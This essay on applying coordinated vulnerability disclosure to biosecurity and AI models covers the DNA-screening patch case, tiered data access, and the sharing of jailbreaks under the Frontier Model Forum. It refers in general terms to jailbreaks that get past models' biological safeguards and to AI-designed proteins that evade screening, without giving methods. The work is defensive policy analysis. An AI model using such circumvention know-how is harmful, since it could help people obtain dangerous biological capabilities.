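Suppose a researcher discovers that a hospital scheduling program lets anyone log in without a password. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the software company privately, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the fault. The company then commonly has about 90 days to write a fix. After that the researcher publishes the details, often even if the fix isn't finished.

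The private report keeps attackers from getting a head start, and the deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, since it might otherwise never spend money on a flaw its customers don't know about. Once the flaw is published, hospitals can see why they should install the update, and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. Publication also helps attackers, but less as more hospitals install the fix. If 10,000 systems have the flaw and owners repair half of the remaining ones each month, about 156 are still exposed after six months.

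Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* notes that US agencies still emphasised coordinated disclosure in July 2026, although AI had made flaws much easier to find.

### When there is no complete fix

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. A description of a software flaw is usually a short-lived hazard, but a description of how to make a virus spread more easily could stay dangerous for decades.

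A private report needs a recipient who can act on it. A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice can tell its developer, but a virus has no manufacturer to notify. A researcher with a finding about a virus could tell a health ministry or a vaccine company, but they might not be able to do much, and each person who hears the finding could leak it.

A 90-day disclosure deadline would also make little sense for a virus, because developing a vaccine takes much longer. A deadline works by threatening to embarrass someone who could fix the problem in time, so it might suit weaknesses in the filter on a hosted AI model. If a model's weights are public, waiting does not make it harmless to publish a weakness.

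These differences have produced different habits. Computer security encourages people who notice a hint of a weakness to investigate it, build a demonstration and publish tools for finding similar ones. Many people who work on deliberate biological threats discourage even looking for weaknesses. A programmer who moves into biosecurity may find this strange or suspect a cover-up. But openness has served computer security well because software companies can issue fixes and users have fairly cheap ways to protect themselves. Researchers who study natural disease are often even more open than programmers, since publishing a paper does not help a natural virus spread.

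### What secrecy costs

If only a dozen people see a claim that a model can help someone make a pathogen, no one else can check it for mistakes. Rechecking can change how a result is understood. The reanalysis of the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, traced some of the novices' apparent lack of skill to bad advice from models. A mistaken reading of a secret study might guide policy for years.

Secrecy also removes the pressure of a publication deadline, so a company has less reason to fix its filter. An independent body could restore some of that pressure by announcing that a company had left a serious problem unresolved, without describing the problem.

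Sharing findings only within confidential groups is likely to hurt small developers most, because these groups tend to form among people who already know each other, and those people mostly work for large companies and governments. A start-up outside the group may keep running a model with a weakness that its bigger competitors fixed months ago.

The argument for small groups is still strong, because the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each person who receives a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 26% with 60 recipients and 92% with 500. A leak can also do more harm in biosecurity. A criminal who learns that defenders have blocked a malicious internet address can get another one, but a working method for getting past a model's biological safeguards is useful to anyone who reads it. That is a good reason to restrict the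 method, but not the updated filter that stops it.

### The DNA-screening gap

The best-documented attempt to handle a biological weakness the way software flaws are handled involved the programs that DNA sellers use to screen orders. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, found that AI protein-design software could produce altered versions of toxic proteins that the screening programs would miss. Virtually all of the potentially harmful sequences in the first test got through, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

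Wittmann and Horvitz dated their internal report 27 October 2023. According to The Tech, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, brought a copy to the workshop and advised them not to distribute it.

The researchers could not fix the problem alone, however, so they had to choose whom to tell. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they made this choice with Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be worth including. Telling such a person adds little risk. But the rule tests only ability, so it could include someone with bad intentions and exclude a small DNA seller that lacks the expertise and badly needs the fix.

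Horvitz also asked Microsoft's security staff how they handle zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that defenders did not previously know about. Their advice led the group to borrow from computer emergency response teams, which control when details of a flaw come out and bring together the people who can fix it. The group included two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, as well as the nonprofit IBBIS and several makers of screening software. At least one of the software makers, Aclid, was a start-up, so small size alone did not keep a company out.

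According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the group worked confidentially for ten months on patches for the screening programs and ways to test them. It withheld the details until DNA companies had widely adopted the patches. *Science* published the results on 2 October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). That was 706 days after the internal report, nearly eight times the usual 90 days. Specialists may have learned the outline sooner from the team's earlier account, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

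### How well the patch worked

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports on tests of programs from four developers. Before being patched, the programs failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. Afterwards, each missed just a few percent.

That is a large improvement, but the "few percent" is an uncertain measure of the remaining danger. Wittmann and colleagues measured the gain mainly on altered proteins that computer predictions rated as more likely to keep working. Nobody tested whether the proteins were toxic, so some of the sequences that still get through may be harmless, and some that the team considered unlikely to work might be dangerous.

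The remaining gap also depends on what sellers do with the orders they catch. If a patched program misses 3% of such sequences, a customer who tries ten has a 26% chance of getting at least one through. But the seller would also catch nine or ten orders from the same customer. Following up on them would probably stop the customer, while merely canceling each order might not.

Patches to screening software don't help with the roughly 20% of orders that nobody screens, and they cover only variants of known dangers. One expert who commented for the Science Media Centre thought predicting harmful proteins that do not exist yet would be a significant challenge. Horvitz has imagined screening programs that update in the background like Windows, which would especially help small sellers because they would not have to follow the research.

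The DNA case suited coordinated disclosure because a handful of organisations made the faulty programs, wanted to fix them, and could do so with more software. A finding about a new way to make a pathogen more dangerous would have none of these advantages. A weakness in a hosted AI model's filter is much closer to the DNA case, so AI developers could probably copy a lot of the procedure.

### Who may see the sensitive data

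Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could check the work and build on it, while others feared that the data would help attackers. As a compromise, the team published the paper but restricted access to some of the data and software.

IBBIS manages access to the restricted material, which it sorts into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most critical software. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement, including a promise not to disclose the material, before receiving it.

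The rules also allow IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed, and provide for a trusted successor if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to pay for the arrangement permanently, which should spare it a funding scare like the CVE programme's. Microsoft believes that *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

Tiered access partly answers the complaint that secrecy hides errors, because a qualified sceptic can apply for access and check the results. It works less well for small companies. A committee can easily verify a university affiliation, but a three-person start-up has to prove its legitimacy in some other way. Signed promises also mainly deter people who have something to lose. And a committee that can judge a few scientists carefully may struggle with several hundred AI developers who all need quick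 decisions.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Large AI developers already have a private channel for sharing information about dangers specific to frontier AI, under an agreement the members of the Frontier Model Forum made in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named the same six companies in testimony to Congress that June.

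The agreement explicitly allows members to tell each other about a model's ability to help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They can also share jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and information about people who try to steal or manipulate models. Companies may use the information they receive only for nine listed safety or security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations.

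According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for prompts with both good and harmful biological uses. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and says members have made concrete improvements, but it gives no counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six members contribute or whether one supplies almost everything, as happened with CISA's automated feed.

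The Forum keeps the agreement narrow on purpose. It argues that focusing on a defined set of risks brings together the teams building the fixes, and that a broader exchange would give them too much irrelevant material. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to regulators. These reasons are sensible, although they come from a member-supported organisation.

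Small developers get little directly from this arrangement. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, but will start with other frontier companies. It also hopes to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish, which could help small developers if they had a way to qualify. Until then, six large companies can learn from each other's mistakes while a start-up has to discover the same problems itself. This unintentionally adds to the advantage that Provos attributes to incumbents.

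### The proposed AI-ISAC

The federal government proposed a group with a broader membership. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, called for an AI-ISAC to share "AI-security threat information" across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office were to set it up. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

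In February 2026 the plan for the centre was still a draft. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that Nick Andersen, then a senior CISA official, described a "pre-decisional memo" making its way through the government and gave no launch date. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already do, and to avoid a design so unpopular that the industry would build a rival.

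The AI-ISAC's prospects have looked worse since October, when President Trump announced a new AI task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The announcement included no role for CISA, which had been leading the AI-ISAC talks (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA was still missing from the task force's public plans in early November (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened by early December, more than 16 months after it was proposed.

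Even if the centre opens, its work may not include biology. The plan's description of the centre does not mention biology, and the examples in the February reports were phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. A jailbreak that makes a model answer dangerous biology questions is a vulnerability in an AI model, so a member could reasonably report it. But the centre would need biologists to assess such reports.

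The government has moved much faster on software flaws. A June 2026 executive order established Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which opened six weeks later. The White House (2026) says the clearinghouse has begun receiving and ranking flaws from across industries. Gold Eagle includes developers of open-source AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), so a smaller developer might be able to join.

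Gold Eagle is currently poorly suited to handling biological findings. The White House's announcement covers only cybersecurity, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported at the launch that the administration had not specified which agency would run it or how it would protect sensitive data. Nobody should send it a dangerous biological finding until the administration has settled both.

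Other proposals concentrate on computer attacks. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an Nvidia group called the Open Secure AI Alliance plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that supports mandatory DNA screening, wants the government to name AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) says this could bring AI companies free services and threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson to expect a turf war between agencies.

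### Could existing centres do the job?

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that a new organisation is unnecessary, because AI is one of many tools that attackers use and nobody has built a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. Existing centres already discuss AI threats, pass information to each other and adapt their advice to particular industries. The government can give them any intelligence it has about AI threats today.

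IT-ISAC would lose influence, and perhaps members, to a new centre, but its argument holds for ordinary cyberattacks. A bank needs to block a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, and would gain little from paying another membership fee to hear about the ones written by models.

The argument is much weaker for biology. IT-ISAC's analysts know malware and Health-ISAC's know attacks on hospitals, but assessing a warning about biological misuse requires someone who understands pathogens. These centres could still offer useful practices, such as anonymous reports and colour codes that show how far a report may be shared. IBBIS may be a better starting point because it already has a committee that judges biological hazards, and it deals with companies as well as universities. It would need more staff and a way to answer urgent requests.

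### What a small developer could receive

A large laboratory might find a jailbreak that works on several models, including the open-weight model that the six-person start-up adapted for biologists. To protect its customers, the start-up needs to know that it should change something, what to change, and whether the change worked, but it does not need to see the jailbreak.

| What the start-up receives | What a leak would give away | Suitable check |
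|---|---|---|
| A warning that names the fix | That a weakness exists | None |
| Its own score on a private test | How weak one model is | Proof that it runs the model |
| Decisions from a filter hosted elsewhere | A little with each question | An account and limits on repeated tries |
| A filter it can download | The whole filter, which attackers could study privately | The company's identity and a named contact |
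| Test prompts or working jailbreaks | Material that attackers could use directly | Identity, purpose and a signed agreement |
| Details of how a model helps with a dangerous procedure | Possibly lasting help with a weapon | Expert review, or no sharing at all |

The warning should describe the remedy and say as little as possible about the weakness. For example, the start-up only needs to be told to install version 4 of the filter by Friday. If the warning included the detail that a particular model answers questions about a certain topic when users phrase them in a certain way, attackers would also learn which model to download. The warning is best sent when the fix is ready, though a very serious weakness might justify asking developers to switch off some biology features earlier.

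A test result can be equally brief. A grading service could run the jailbreak against the start-up's patched model and return only a pass or a fail, so the start-up learns whether the fix works without handling the jailbreak. Marshall and colleagues similarly withheld the topic on which most models failed. A developer that fails repeatedly would have to guess what is wrong, so the service could then offer advice by phone, or vet one employee and show that person more.

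Updated filters are harder to share. A downloaded filter runs privately and cheaply, but an attacker who obtains it can try thousands of rewordings unobserved until one gets through. The operator of a filter on a central server can notice such attempts, but the start-up using it must send its customers' questions to someone else, which a customer such as a drug company might refuse to allow. SecureDNA's encryption solves a similar problem for DNA sellers, who can check orders without revealing them or holding the list of dangerous sequences. Questions in ordinary language are much harder to compare this way than DNA sequences, so for now AI developers may have to choose between filters that attackers can test unobserved and filters that reveal customers' questions to a third party.

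Only a developer that wants to build its own filter or study the weakness needs the more dangerous material. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes setting the conditions for using a biological AI tool according to its risk, and the same principle could apply to findings about language models. IBBIS's rules already provide most of the procedure.

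Reviewing applications need not be expensive. If each one took two hours, reviewing 1,000 small developers would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year for one full-time reviewer. Finding a qualified reviewer would be harder than funding the position. Approvals would also need renewing, because people change jobs and start-ups can change owners within months.
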